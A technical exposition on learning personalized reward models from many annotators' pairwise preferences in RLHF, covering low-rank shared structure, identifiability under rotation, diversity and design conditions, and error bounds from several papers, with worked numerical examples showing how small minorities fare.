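With ten annotators, assuming that their reward vectors span at most ten directions rules nothing out, because this is true of any ten vectors. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, also compare learning with and without the shared structure. Their error bounds depend on the logarithm of the size of the class of possible rewards. This logarithm is of order $dr + Mr$ with the shared structure and $Md$ without it (up to a logarithmic factor).

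### What the answers determine

For any $r \times r$ rotation matrix $Q$, replacing $U$ by $UQ$ and every $\alpha_m$ by $Q^\top\alpha_m$ leaves each product $U\alpha_m$ unchanged, because $QQ^\top = I$. All rewards and choice probabilities therefore stay the same, so the two versions cannot be distinguished using any dataset.

For example, let $r = 2$, with one column of $U$ pointing towards brevity and the other towards warmth. Anna cares only about brevity, with weights (1, 0), and Ben only about warmth, with weights (0, 1). Rotating the columns by 45 degrees gives one column for "brief and warm" and another for "brief and cold". Anna's weights are now (0.71, 0.71) and Ben's are (0.71, −0.71). Anna now appears to value two things equally, and Ben appears to dislike something that Anna likes, although both score every response as before.

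An optimizer returns whichever equivalent version of $U$ it happens to reach, so one should not read the columns of a fitted $U$ as "values" that the annotators hold. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, fit a model of this kind without requiring perpendicular columns, which allows any invertible matrix $R$ in place of $Q$ (with $R^{-1}$ applied to the weights). They point out that one can then change a column's similarity to a named concept at will without changing any prediction. The matrix $R$ has $r^2$ entries, so $r^2$ of the parameters in the table are redundant. With ten annotators, these account for exactly the surplus of 100.

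The choice of basis does not affect the reward parameters $\theta_m$, the $r$-dimensional subspace spanned by the columns of $U$, or the average direction $U\bar\alpha$, where $\bar\alpha$ is the mean of the weights. Eldagla and colleagues therefore report only the average direction and each user's own direction. When they need axes, they take the principal axes of the users' deviations from the average and rotate them towards a simpler pattern using varimax, a standard criterion. These axes depend on the users' rewards and not on the arbitrary basis, but a different sample of users would give different axes.

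Naming a direction is hard even when the data determine it. A common method is to have a language model write pairs of texts that differ in one concept, such as fluency, and average the differences between their feature vectors. Eldagla and colleagues did this for six concepts, using two language models and identical prompts. The two models' directions for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.67, and the cosine for "repetition" was −0.25. Noise doesn't explain the difference, since directions computed from two halves of one model's texts had a cosine of about 0.95.

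### The questions must vary in every direction

Zhong and colleagues impose one condition on the questions and another on the annotators. Let $\Sigma_*$ be the covariance matrix of the feature differences under the distribution that generates the pairs, so that each $\Sigma_m$ approaches $\Sigma_*$ as $n$ grows. The condition on the questions, or design condition, requires all eigenvalues of $\Sigma_*$ to lie between two positive constants.

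If the two items in a pair never differ along some direction $v$, sharing across annotators does not help. Adding any multiple of $v$ to every column of $U$ keeps the rank at most $r$ and leaves every choice probability unchanged.

Sharing can, however, make up for gaps in one person's questions. If $U$ is known, annotator $m$'s answers determine $\alpha_m$ as soon as the $r \times r$ matrix $U^\top\Sigma_m U$ is invertible, and $r$ well-chosen comparisons are enough for that. In the example with length and warnings, the annotator could have skipped the warning pairs altogether. (The theorem of Zhong and colleagues draws everybody's pairs from the same distribution, so it doesn't exploit this.)

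The condition is demanding for language-model features. They will hardly vary along some of their thousands of directions, so the lower constant is close to zero and the error bound is weak. Zhong and colleagues note that one can add $\lambda I$ to the covariance matrix here too, as in the single-annotator bound.

Park and colleagues allow the $r$ scores to be nonlinear functions of the features, computed for instance by a small neural network. They must therefore assume that two sets of scores giving nearly the same rewards for a diverse population are nearly the same up to a rotation. When the scores are linear, this can be proved if the features vary in every direction.

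Both papers also require each annotator's own sample to be representative, with $\Sigma_m$ (or its counterpart for the scores) within about 10% of its population value. In the linear case, this takes more than $d$ comparisons from each annotator, which is awkward because the method is meant to reduce the number of comparisons needed.

### The weights must span every direction

The condition on the annotators concerns the matrix

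$$\Lambda = \frac1M \sum_{m=1}^M \alpha_m\alpha_m^\top ,$$

whose eigenvalues $\nu_1 \ge \dots \ge \nu_r$ are unaffected by rotations of $U$. Zhong and colleagues assume that $\nu_r$ is positive and that the condition number $\nu_1/\nu_r$ is bounded by a constant. If all $\alpha_m$ have length 1, the eigenvalues add up to 1, so $\nu_r$ is at most $1/r$, which it reaches when the population is perfectly balanced. A condition number of $c$ guarantees that $\nu_r$ is at least $1/(cr)$. Park and colleagues assume a lower bound of this kind directly, with $\nu_r$ at least a constant times $1/r$.

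To see what the eigenvalues measure, suppose the weights are known and only the columns of $U$ are not. A comparison by annotator $m$ says something about column $u_j$ only in proportion to that person's weight on it. Summing the Fisher information over all comparisons (in the basis where $\Lambda$ is diagonal) gives $\kappa\, n M \nu_j \Sigma$ for column $u_j$, where $\kappa$ is again a typical value of $p(1-p)$. The squared error of that column in the data norm is then about

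$$\frac{d}{\kappa\, n\, M\nu_j},$$

as if $M\nu_j$ annotators had answered questions about $u_j$ and nothing else.

Suppose $r = 2$ and, of 1,000 annotators, 990 put all their weight on $u_1$ and 10 put all theirs on $u_2$. Then $\Lambda$ is diagonal with entries 0.99 and 0.01, and its condition number is 99. With $d = 100$ features, $n = 100$ comparisons per annotator and $\kappa = 1/4$, the squared error is 0.004 for $u_1$ and 0.4 for $u_2$. If the annotators were split evenly, both eigenvalues would be 0.5, the condition number would be 1, and the squared error would be 0.008 for both $u_1$ and $u_2$.

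The imbalance does not hurt the majority in the lopsided population. The ten minority annotators still do better under the shared model than with separate fits, which would give each of them a squared error of about 4. But each of them effectively pools data with only the other nine, because the 990 majority annotators contribute almost nothing to the estimate of the minority's direction.

A condition number of 99 is still a constant, so the theorem applies, but its hidden constants are so large that it guarantees very little for the minority. If $M$ grows while the minority stays at ten people, the condition number grows in proportion to $M$ and the assumption fails.

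Zhong and colleagues bound the total error over all annotators without using diversity. They need diversity to turn that bound into a guarantee for each person, because with 1,000 annotators the average error can be small even when the error for ten of them is large. Their simulation has 24 annotators in three groups of eight. Each group has its own direction, and individual weights deviate from the group's by at most 5%. This population is balanced, with a condition number of almost exactly 1, so the simulation can't show what happens to a small minority.

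"Diversity" in this sense is also different from disagreement. Annotators can be nearly identical as long as the population as a whole covers every direction. Two equal camps that want exactly opposite things disagree as much as possible, but they span only one direction, so the condition fails when $r = 2$.

The condition is also harder to meet when annotators largely agree. Suppose $r = 10$ and every annotator puts 90% of their squared weight on a common direction, such as a liking for correct answers. If the remaining 10% is spread evenly over the other nine directions, the condition number is $0.9/(0.1/9) = 81$. The common direction is then easy to learn, but it is hard to learn the personal directions, which are the reason for fitting separate rewards.

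### Signed weights and mixtures

LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, requires each annotator's $r$ weights to be nonnegative and sum to one, whereas the conditions so far allow weights of either sign. Each annotator's reward is then a weighted average of $r$ basic rewards, whose parameters need not be perpendicular or of unit length. An annotator can therefore be described as, for example, 70% one type and 30% another.

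With a single basic reward, the only weight that satisfies the restriction is 1, so everyone has the same reward and the model is equivalent to a pooled one. It cannot represent two people with opposite preferences, which signed weights can do with one direction by giving one person +1 and the other −1.

Eldagla and colleagues tested this on 60 simulated users who judged a common set of responses. For 37% of the distinct response pairs, at least two users disagreed about which response was better. With one direction, their method, which has signed weights, predicted 89.0% of held-out choices, while LoRe predicted 50.9%, about as good as guessing. With two directions, LoRe reached 88.8%. It can use $v$ and $-v$ as its two basic rewards, and mixing them in proportions $w$ and $1-w$ gives $(2w-1)v$, whose coefficient can have either sign.

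The same construction works for any rank. The annotators' rewards are points in an $r$-dimensional subspace, and $r+1$ corners placed far enough out will enclose them all, so the restriction requires at most one extra column. The extra column matters a great deal when $r = 1$ but very little when $r = 10$.

Restricted weights remove part of the freedom to change the basis, because most rotations would make somebody's weight negative. Eldagla and colleagues describe losing this property as a drawback of signed weights. But the restriction alone doesn't make the columns unique. With two basic rewards, the annotators' parameters lie on a line segment between them, and any longer segment containing that one fits the answers equally well. Someone who is 100% one type under the shorter segment may be only 80% that type under the longer one. Reading the columns as types of people therefore requires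 a further assumption, such as that the segment is as short as the data allow.

### When the rank is only approximately right

Zhong et al. and Park et al. both assume that the shared structure holds exactly. A more realistic model is $\theta_m = U\alpha_m + e_m$, where $e_m$ is the part of annotator $m$'s taste outside the shared directions.

An annotator has true weights of (0.4, −0.4), but we fit the earlier model, in which everyone weights length and warnings equally. If 99% of the questions are about length, the fitted weights converge to about (0.39, 0.39), which wrongly implies that this person likes warnings. The standard error is 0.065 after 1,000 answers, and more answers of the same kind shrink it without correcting the mistake. The squared data norm of the mistake is only 0.006, so predictions on similar questions would show little sign of it.

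For the population as a whole, rescale the features so that $\Sigma_* = I$, and let $\nu_1 \ge \nu_2 \ge \dots$ now stand for all the eigenvalues of $\Theta\Theta^\top/M$, without stopping at $r$. By the Eckart–Young theorem, a standard result about low-rank approximation, the best rank-$r$ matrix misses $\Theta$ by an average squared error equal to the sum of the remaining eigenvalues. Adding the variance from the parameter count gives, roughly and for large $n$,

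$$\text{average squared error} \;\approx\; \sum_{j>r}\nu_j \;+\; \frac{r}{\kappa n}\Big(1 + \frac dM\Big).$$

The sum is a bias that no amount of data removes, like the term $b^2$ for the pooled fit. (The curvature of $\sigma$ shifts the limit somewhat, as it did there.) A larger $r$ reduces the bias and raises the variance. One more direction lowers the average error only if

$$\nu_{r+1} > \frac{1}{\kappa n}\Big(1+\frac dM\Big).$$

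With $d = 4{,}000$, $M = 1{,}000$ and $\kappa = 1/4$, the right side is $20/n$. At 100 comparisons per annotator, a direction is worth including only if it contributes at least 0.2 to the average squared reward gap. At 1,000 comparisons, the threshold falls to 0.02. The best $r$ therefore grows with the amount of data when the population's eigenvalues tail off gradually.

In practice the eigenvalues are unknown, so researchers usually try several ranks and measure the accuracy of each on held-out comparisons. The number of tastes we can name is a poor guide to the rank. Eldagla and colleagues built their simulated users from ten concepts, but accuracy stopped improving at four directions, probably because the concepts' directions overlap.

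If $r$ exceeds the true rank, $\nu_r$ is zero, so the diversity condition fails and the surplus columns fit noise. On Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons by people in five countries, Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe with one direction predicted about as well as the pretrained reward model it started from. With five or more directions, it was 3.2 percentage points worse, although it fitted 99.5% of its training pairs. Their own method penalizes large reward parameters, and its accuracy was about the same at every rank from 1 to 20. Such a penalty can make the exact choice of $r$ less important.

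Average accuracy can still be the wrong criterion. In the population of 990 and 10, with $d = 100$ and $n = 100$, the threshold for a second direction is 0.044 and $\nu_2$ is 0.01. The formula therefore favors $r = 1$, with an average squared error of 0.054 compared with 0.088 for $r = 2$. For the ten minority annotators, however, the squared error is about 1.04 with $r = 1$ and 0.48 with $r = 2$. The smaller model omits the only direction they care about and predicts their choices no better than chance. This lowers average accuracy too little to detect easily, but comparing ranks by the accuracy for each annotator, or at least for the worst-predicted ones, would reveal the problem.

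## The error bound for joint estimation, step by step

If the number of unknowns per annotator determined the error, joint estimation would give everyone a squared error of order $(r + dr/M)/n$, for $r$ personal weights and a share of the $dr$ entries of $U$. Zhong and colleagues prove a weaker bound. Their estimator chooses $U$ and all the $\alpha_m$ together so as to make the $Mn$ answers as probable as possible. They first posted the work in March 2024, and the revised version has the following theorem. Under the diversity and design conditions, and if $n$ is much larger than $d + \log(M/\delta)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every annotator's estimate satisfies

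$$\|\hat\theta_m - \theta_m^*\|_{\Sigma_m}^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac1n\Big(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac M\delta\Big).$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant that depends on the cap on the rewards, the spread of the features and the balance of the population, but not on $n$, $M$, $d$ or $r$. (The paper's appendix restates the theorem with $r\log(M/\delta)/M$ as the last term. The proof there gives $\log(M/\delta)$, as in the main text.)

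A large enough population makes the term with $d$ negligible, which is the point of sharing. But the bound has $r^2$ and $dr^2\log d/M$ where the count of unknowns has $r$ and $dr/M$. The proof shows how these extra factors arise, and that at least one is probably avoidable.

### The total error over all annotators

The proof begins like the one for a single annotator. Let $\Delta_m = \hat\theta_m - \theta_m^*$, and let

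$$E = \sum_{m=1}^M\sum_{i=1}^n \langle \Delta_m, X_{m,i}\rangle^2 = n\sum_{m=1}^M \|\Delta_m\|_{\Sigma_m}^2$$

be the total squared error over all $Mn$ reward gaps in the data. Comparing the likelihoods of the estimate and the true parameters, with the same lower limit $\gamma$ on the curvature, gives

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,E \;\le\; \sum_{m=1}^M\sum_{i=1}^n \varepsilon_{m,i}\,\langle \Delta_m, X_{m,i}\rangle,$$

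where $\varepsilon_{m,i} = y_{m,i} - p_{m,i}$ is the random part of an answer. The right side measures how closely the errors line up with the noise, so $E$ can be large only if the model has enough freedom to fit the noise.

Separate fits have $d$ free parameters per annotator, so $E$ is of order $Md$. Under the shared model, the true and estimated parameter matrices each have rank at most $r$, so their difference has rank at most $2r$, and all $M$ error vectors lie in one subspace of dimension $2r$. If that subspace did not depend on the answers, only the part of each annotator's noise within $2r$ dimensions would matter. Each answer has variance at most $1/4$, so the expected squared length of that part would be at most $2r/4$, and $E$ would be of order $Mr$.

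In fact the subspace depends on the noise, since the fit chooses it to suit the answers. Zhong and colleagues deal with this by placing a finite grid over all possible subspaces. They apply the argument to every subspace in the grid at once, which adds the logarithm of the number of grid points to the bound. A grid in which every subspace has a neighbor within a distance of about $r/d$ is fine enough, and the logarithm of its size is of order $rd\log d$. The result is

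$$E \;\lesssim\; Mr + rd\log d + \log(1/\delta).$$

Dividing by $Mn$ gives an average squared error of order $(r + rd\log d/M)/n$. Apart from the factor $\log d$, this is the number of unknowns divided by $Mn$.

### From the total error to the shared directions

To turn this total into a guarantee for each annotator, the proof next shows that the estimated $\hat U$, after the best rotation, is close to the true $U$.

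Because the features vary in every direction, a small error in the reward gaps implies a small distance between the parameter matrices, and $\|\hat\Theta - \Theta^*\|_F^2 \lesssim E/n$. (The subscript $F$ stands for the Frobenius norm, whose square is the sum of all squared entries.) The Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result about how far the leading directions of a matrix can turn when its entries change a little, converts this distance into an error in $U$. The turn is small if the change is small compared with the strength of the weakest direction. The $M$ annotators' squared weights on the weakest shared direction add up to $M\nu_r$, where $\nu_r$ is again the smallest eigenvalue of $\Lambda$. For a rotation $O$ the theorem gives

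$$\|\hat U O - U\|_F^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{\nu_1}{\nu_r}\cdot\frac{1}{M\nu_r}\cdot\frac{E}{n}.$$

The first factor is the condition number, which the diversity condition bounds by a constant. Since $\nu_r$ is only about $1/r$ even in a balanced population (with weights of length 1), dividing by $M\nu_r$ instead of $M$ costs a factor of $r$:

$$\|\hat U O - U\|_F^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac rM\cdot\frac{Mr + rd\log d + \log(1/\delta)}{n} \;=\; \frac1n\Big(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \frac{r\log(1/\delta)}{M}\Big).$$

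One factor of $r$ in $r^2$ is the number of personal weights that each annotator adds to the total error, and the other comes from spreading everyone's weight over $r$ directions.

The personal weights probably don't belong in this bound. An error in Anna's weights on brevity and warmth misplaces her reward within the shared subspace, but it doesn't rotate the subspace. This application of the Davis–Kahan theorem uses only the overall distance between $\hat\Theta$ and $\Theta^*$, so the bound on the error in $U$ includes errors in the weights too. That is why the bound levels off at $r^2/n$, even with infinitely many annotators.

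### From the shared directions to each annotator

Once $\hat U$ is fixed, estimating one annotator's weights $\alpha_m$ is a logistic regression on the $r$ scores $\hat U^\top X_{m,i}$. Randomness in the answers contributes a squared error of order $(r + \log(1/\delta))/n$, as in the single-annotator bound with $r$ in place of $d$. Because $\hat U$ is also estimated, even the true weights give choice probabilities that are off by up to a constant times $\|\hat U - U\|_F$ (with $\hat U$ already rotated). This adds a term proportional to $\|\hat U - U\|_F^2$ to the bound on the annotator's squared error.

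Adding the two contributions and requiring the guarantee to hold for all $M$ people at once gives the theorem. Apart from the logarithm, almost all of the bound comes from learning $U$, and the personal weights add little.

This proof uses the cap on the rewards more often than the single-annotator proof did. The squared error gains a factor of $1/\gamma^2$ in the bound on $E$ and another when the error in $\hat U$ carries over to $\alpha_m$. When the largest possible reward gap is 4, each factor is about 3,200, so the theorem doesn't help in choosing a sample size, but it does describe how the error scales with $M$, $d$ and $r$.

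### The bound in numbers

The table uses $d = 4{,}096$, a realistic feature size, with $r = 8$ and $\delta = 0.05$. It omits all constants and the common factor $1/n$, so each entry is roughly proportional to the number of comparisons one annotator needs to make for a given accuracy.

| | $M = 1{,}000$ | $M = 100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fits, $d + \log(M/\delta)$ | 4,100 | 4,100 |
| Joint fit, guarantee for every annotator | 2,250 | 100 |
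| Joint fit, guarantee for the average | 280 | 11 |
| Count of unknowns, $r + dr/M$ | 41 | 8 |

With a thousand annotators, the theorem gives a reduction of less than half in the number of comparisons, although counting unknowns suggests a reduction of 99%. The middle term contributes about 2,180 of the 2,250. The factor $\log d$ accounts for most of the increase from 41 to 280, and dividing by $\nu_r$ accounts for the increase from 280 to 2,250.

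The guarantee for every annotator improves on separate fits only when $M$ exceeds roughly $r^2\log d$, which is a little over 500 here. At $M = 100{,}000$ the improvement is a factor of 40, and $r^2 = 64$ is the largest term.

### More than d comparisons from everybody

The table also assumes that $n$ is much larger than $d$, which is the most restrictive condition in the theorem. It ensures that every $\Sigma_m$ is within 10% of $\Sigma_*$. If feature differences are Gaussian, the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_m$ relative to $\Sigma_*$ range from about $(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$. Keeping the largest eigenvalue below 1.1 then requires $n \approx 420d$, or 1.7 million comparisons from each person when $d = 4{,}096$.

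If we loosen the 10% tolerance and let $\Sigma_m$ differ from $\Sigma_*$ by up to a factor of two in either direction, $n \approx 12d$ is enough, which is still 48,000 comparisons per person. The constant in the theorem gets somewhat larger.

By then, fitting each annotator separately can also give useful estimates. When all comparisons are close to coin flips, the expected squared error of a separate fit is about $4d/n$, so it predicts reward gaps to within about 0.6 at $n = 12d$ and 0.1 at $n = 420d$. People want to share information between annotators because each annotator has answered perhaps 20 or 100 questions. With 100 answers, $\Sigma_m$ has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096, so the theorem does not apply.

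Some of the proof works without $n > d$. Zhong and colleagues use this condition when bounding $E$, to show that the grid is fine enough, but a grid with spacing of order $r/n$ would also work because all parameters have length at most $B$. The only change in the result is that $\log n$ replaces $\log d$. The guarantee for the average therefore still holds when $n < d$, but in the data norm it then covers only the pairs that people judged.

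The condition is harder to avoid in the step from reward gaps to parameters. If an annotator's pairs miss most directions, the error in $\hat\theta_m$ can be large even when the error on those pairs is small. The last step also uses the condition, because $\hat U$ partly fits the noise in annotator $m$'s own answers. One could avoid this by estimating $U$ from half of each annotator's comparisons and the weights from the other half.

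Real annotators also make different numbers of comparisons. Zhong and colleagues note that their results still hold if $n$ stands for the smallest number that any annotator made. If one person stops after five comparisons, $n$ is at most five, and the bound is then too loose to be useful for any annotator.

### Joint estimation in a simulation

Zhong and colleagues compared joint estimation with separate and pooled fits on simulated data, with $d = 24$, $r = 3$ and the balanced population of $M = 24$ annotators described earlier. Each of the three prompts had nine possible responses, and annotators compared the first eight with the ninth, which made 24 pairs in total. Half of the annotators answered $n$ questions and the other half answered $2n$. They ran 100 repetitions at each value of $n$, from 150 to 3,000.

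The plots show the quality of the final decision, not the reward error. A policy fixes one response per prompt for everybody, and each method picks one of the $9^3 = 729$ possible policies, aiming for the highest geometric mean of the annotators' values. The loss is the shortfall from the best policy. Joint estimation had a smaller loss than separate fits at every sample size, although separate fits improved with more data. Pooling also did worse, with a substantial loss that more data did not remove, whether it weighted comparisons or annotators equally.

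The theorem doesn't predict this advantage. With $\delta = 0.05$, the expression in brackets is about 44 for the joint fit and 30 for separate fits, so by this bound joint estimation should need more data. But the joint fit has only 6 unknowns per annotator, compared with 24 for separate fits, and the guarantee for the average is about 13, which also favors the joint fit. This suggests that the extra factor of $r$ comes from a weakness in the proof and doesn't reflect how much data joint estimation needs.

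The comparison does not fully isolate the benefit of sharing, because the joint method also used pessimism. It chose the policy that does best under the least favorable rewards compatible with the data, while the other methods treated their estimated rewards as exact. Pessimism may explain some of the joint method's advantage, although Zhong and colleagues say that their measurements of estimation error also support the benefit of sharing. The setting was also favorable, with $n$ always at least six times $d$.

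### How tight the bound is

Statisticians have studied the same structure for longer in linear regression, where each annotator reports a number $\langle\theta_m, X\rangle$ plus noise instead of choosing between two responses. They usually measure error by the sine of the largest angle between the estimated and true subspaces, which is 0 if the two coincide and 1 if the estimate misses some shared direction completely.

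*The Geometry of Multitask Learning* (Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe, 2026) reviews this work. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan, 2021) bounds the squared sine by order $d/(Mn\nu_r^2)$, up to logarithms. In a balanced population this is $dr^2/(Mn)$, a factor of $r$ larger than the paper's lower bound of $dr/(Mn)$. Zhong and colleagues link their own extra factor to this unresolved gap.

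Niu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Shared Representations*, closed the gap for linear regression when the population is balanced, showing that the lower figure is correct. Duchi, Feldman and colleagues (2022) allowed the noise to depend on the person and on the covariates. The noise in a binary answer also depends on both, since its variance is $p(1-p)$, but their model still assumes that the average response is linear. Tian, Gu and Feng (2023), in *Learning from Similar Linear Representations*, allowed annotators' subspaces to be similar rather than identical, and some annotators to fit no common structure. They also proved what they believe to be the first lower bound for the regression parameters in a shared model, and they acknowledge that their upper bound depends on $r$ more strongly than it should.

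For binary answers, the sharpest result comes from Cai and colleagues. One of their models has $y = 1$ with probability $\sigma(\langle\theta_m, X\rangle)$, which is the linear Bradley–Terry model. They assume that feature differences are Gaussian with covariance $I$, that every $\theta_m$ has length at most 1, and that the rank is known. The best achievable error is then

$$\sin^2 \;\asymp\; \frac{d}{Mn\,\nu_r} + \frac{d}{Mn^2\,\nu_r^2},$$

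or 1 if the right side is larger. The symbol $\asymp$ means that an upper and a lower bound agree up to constants. Both terms vanish as $M$ grows, so there is no leftover like the $r^2/n$ in the bound on $\hat U$.

In a balanced population with $n \ge r$, the first term dominates and equals $dr/(Mn)$. If we estimate $U$ from half of the comparisons and fit each person's $r$ weights to the other half, the squared error for each annotator is of order $(r + dr/M)/n$, ignoring the logarithm needed to cover everyone at once. The numerator is the number of unknowns per annotator, and with a thousand annotators it is 41 rather than 2,250 under these assumptions.

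The upper bound doesn't require $n > d$ either. With the logistic function, it holds for all $n \ge 2$. The matching lower bound requires $n$ to be at least a constant times $r$.

### How a few answers per person can be enough

The method is much simpler than maximum likelihood. Cai and colleagues average $y_iX_i$ over each annotator's comparisons. When $X$ is Gaussian, Stein's identity implies that the expected value of this average is a positive multiple of $\theta_m$. With $n < d$, each average is a very noisy estimate of the direction of $\theta_m$, but it is not biased towards any wrong direction. They then stack the $M$ averages into a matrix and use a singular value decomposition to compute its $r$ leading directions, which form $\hat U$.

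(Replacing $y_i$ by $y_i - \tfrac12$ leaves the expected value unchanged and halves the variance of the noise in each coordinate. The average then has a plain meaning. It is half the mean difference between the features of the responses that the annotator preferred and those of the responses they rejected.)

Each person needs to give at least two answers because opposing weights can cancel out when everyone answers only once. Suppose half of the annotators have a positive weight on some direction and the other half have an equally large negative one. One answer per person then gives no information about the direction. If everyone answers twice, both of a person's answers depend on the same weight, so the way they vary together reveals the direction. This is also why second answers made it possible to tell the divided population from the uniform one when the data were pooled. A person who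 gives $n$ answers provides about $n^2/2$ pairs of answers, which is why the second term contains $n^2$.

The second term is larger than the first when $n$ is below $1/\nu_r$, which is $r$ in a balanced population. Above that point, only the total number of comparisons matters for learning $U$. With $r = 8$, a budget of 100,000 comparisons gives about the same accuracy whether 1,000 people answer 100 questions each or 10,000 people answer 10 each. With 50,000 people and 2 questions each, the second term is four times the first. In a linear-regression simulation, Cai and colleagues found that the sine of the angle fell roughly as $\nu_r^{-0.91}$ below the transition and as $\nu_r^{-0.54}$ above it, close to the predicted powers of $-1$ and $-1/2$.

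The new rate is also better for minorities because it no longer depends on the largest eigenvalue $\nu_1$. The best earlier upper bounds and the Davis–Kahan step of Zhong and colleagues have a factor of $\nu_1/\nu_r^2$ where the new rate has $1/\nu_r$. In the population of 990 and 10 annotators, with $d = n = 100$, the older form gives 9.9 for the squared sine, which is uninformative because a sine can't exceed 1. In the new rate, each of the two terms is 0.1.

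The extreme case is a single dissenter among $M$ annotators, where $\nu_r = 1/M$. The older form gives $dM/n$, which gets worse with every additional person who agrees with the majority. The new rate gives $d/n$ when $M \le n$, so the dissenter's error is of the same order as with a separate fit. Cai and colleagues also simulated logistic answers with $d = 20$, $n = 200$ and $M = 4{,}000$. Raising the share of annotators on the weaker direction from 1% to 3% reduced the error substantially, while raising the share on the stronger direction hardly changed it after an initial improvement.

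### What the Gaussian assumption does

Dropping the condition $n > d$ requires a strong assumption about the features. A two-dimensional example shows what happens without this assumption. Suppose feature differences are $(\pm3, 0)$ with probability $1/9$ and $(0, \pm1.06)$ otherwise, with both signs equally likely. Each coordinate has variance 1 and the two are uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix is $I$, but the distribution is far from Gaussian. For an annotator with $\theta = (1, 1)$, who cares equally about both features, the expected value of $y_iX_i$ is $(0.151, 0.229)$, which points about 12 degrees away from $\theta$.

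The curvature of $\sigma$ causes this error. A difference of 3 in the first feature makes the answer nearly certain, so the average underestimates that feature's weight. If every annotator had this $\theta$, the estimated subspace would be off by the same 12 degrees however many annotators took part. Maximum likelihood doesn't have this problem because it accounts for the shape of $\sigma$.

Cai and colleagues extend the upper bound to Gaussian features with unequal spread, provided that all annotators share one covariance matrix and its eigenvalues are not too different. They first rescale the features, using separate data to estimate the covariance if it is unknown. They leave open the cases where the features are non-Gaussian or the covariance differs between annotators. Language-model features may well have both problems, as well as a large ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues.

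Their result for linear regression allows any well-conditioned set of feature differences, Gaussian or not, but it again requires $n \ge d$, because the method starts with a separate least-squares fit for each annotator. So no proof yet achieves the count of unknowns for realistic features and a small number of binary comparisons per person. The 41 in the table is the best case, and the 2,250 is what Zhong and colleagues guarantee under broader conditions when $n$ is much larger than $d$.

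### Computing the estimate

The theorem of Zhong and colleagues concerns the parameters with the highest likelihood, and finding them is not a convex problem. The parameters $(U, \alpha)$ and $(-U, -\alpha)$ give identical rewards, so they fit the answers equally well. Their midpoint is zero, which predicts a coin flip for every comparison. If the two solutions fit better than a coin flip, the loss is higher at the midpoint than at either of them, which is impossible for a convex function. An optimizer may therefore stop at a solution that is only locally best. The paper's remarks on computation address choosing the policy, not this problem.

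The proof doesn't need the exact optimum, however. The first inequality requires only that the solution fit the data at least as well as the true parameters do. The later steps assume that $\hat\alpha_m$ are the best weights for $\hat U$, which are easy to compute because the problem is convex once $\hat U$ is fixed. In a simulation, the true parameters are known, so one can check the first condition directly. With real annotators they are unknown, and running the optimizer from several starting points gives some reassurance but no guarantee.

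Singular value decomposition avoids the difficulty, because standard software reliably finds the leading directions of a matrix. A natural procedure is to get $\hat U$ from the averages of $y_iX_i$, fit each person's weights by logistic regression, and then alternately improve $U$ and the weights. Each of these alternating steps is a convex problem if the columns of $U$ don't have to be perpendicular, and dropping that requirement doesn't change the set of possible rewards. The Gaussian theory covers the starting point. Each step raises the likelihood, but that alone doesn't show that the procedure reaches the optimum.

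Fitting every annotator separately and then computing the leading directions of the fitted parameters can give the wrong directions, even with unlimited annotators, if the errors of the separate fits are larger in some directions than in others. The leading directions then partly reflect noise instead of shared taste. Cai and colleagues showed this for linear regression with $d = 20$, $r = 2$ and $n = 40$. As $M$ rose from 200 to about 200,000, the sine of the angle leveled off at 0.20. It fell to 0.005 when they rescaled the fitted parameters to make the average error equal in all directions before computing the leading directions, then undid the rescaling.

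## Other models of shared structure and their bounds

Joint maximum likelihood is non-convex because it fixes the rank at $r$. A penalty that favors low rank without imposing it avoids this problem. Lu and Negahban (2014) proved an error bound for this approach in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, ten years before the work of Zhong and colleagues. Other researchers have changed the model itself by giving all annotators a common measure of distance, computing each annotator's tastes from known facts about them, or letting the shared scores be nonlinear.

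### A penalty instead of a fixed rank

Lu and Negahban model rewards as a table with one row for each of $M$ annotators and one column for each of $J$ items, such as films. The items have no features. Annotator $m$ prefers item $j$ to item $k$ with probability $\sigma(S_{mj} - S_{mk})$, where $S_{mj}$ is annotator $m$'s reward for item $j$. Comparisons don't reveal the overall level of an annotator's rewards, so each row is set to sum to zero. The table has rank $r$ if every row is a linear combination of the same $r$ rows.

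The estimate minimizes the average logistic loss plus $\lambda$ times the nuclear norm of the table, which is the sum of its singular values. Penalizing this sum pushes small singular values to exactly zero, much as a penalty on absolute values does for individual coefficients. This lowers the table's rank, which is the number of nonzero singular values. The problem is convex because the logistic loss and the nuclear norm are both convex.

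The penalty has to be strong enough to remove patterns that noise alone could produce. Let $N = Mn$ be the total number of comparisons, and divide the table by $\sqrt{MJ}$, so that its squared Frobenius norm is the mean squared reward. The gradient of the loss at the true table is then a random matrix. Lu and Negahban show that its largest singular value is at most of order $\sqrt{(M+J)\log(M+J)/N}$, and they set $\lambda$ to a multiple of this. If $\Delta$ is the error of the rescaled table, with nuclear norm $\|\Delta\|_*$, and the true rank is $r$, then

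$$\gamma\,\|\Delta\|_F^2 \;\lesssim\; \lambda\,\|\Delta\|_* \;\lesssim\; \lambda\sqrt r\,\|\Delta\|_F .$$

The first inequality is the familiar comparison of curvature with noise. The second holds because the penalty keeps most of the error within about $2r$ directions, and the sum of $k$ numbers is at most $\sqrt k$ times the root of their sum of squares. Solving for the error gives

$$\|\Delta\|_F^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{\lambda^2 r}{\gamma^2} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\log(M+J)}{n}\Big(r + \frac{rJ}{M}\Big).$$

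The left side is the mean squared error over all entries of the table. Up to the logarithm and $\gamma$, the right side is the number of unknowns per annotator divided by $n$, with $J$ in place of $d$. The rate is therefore the same as in Zhong and colleagues' intermediate guarantee for the average, and the bound gives no better guarantee for small minorities.

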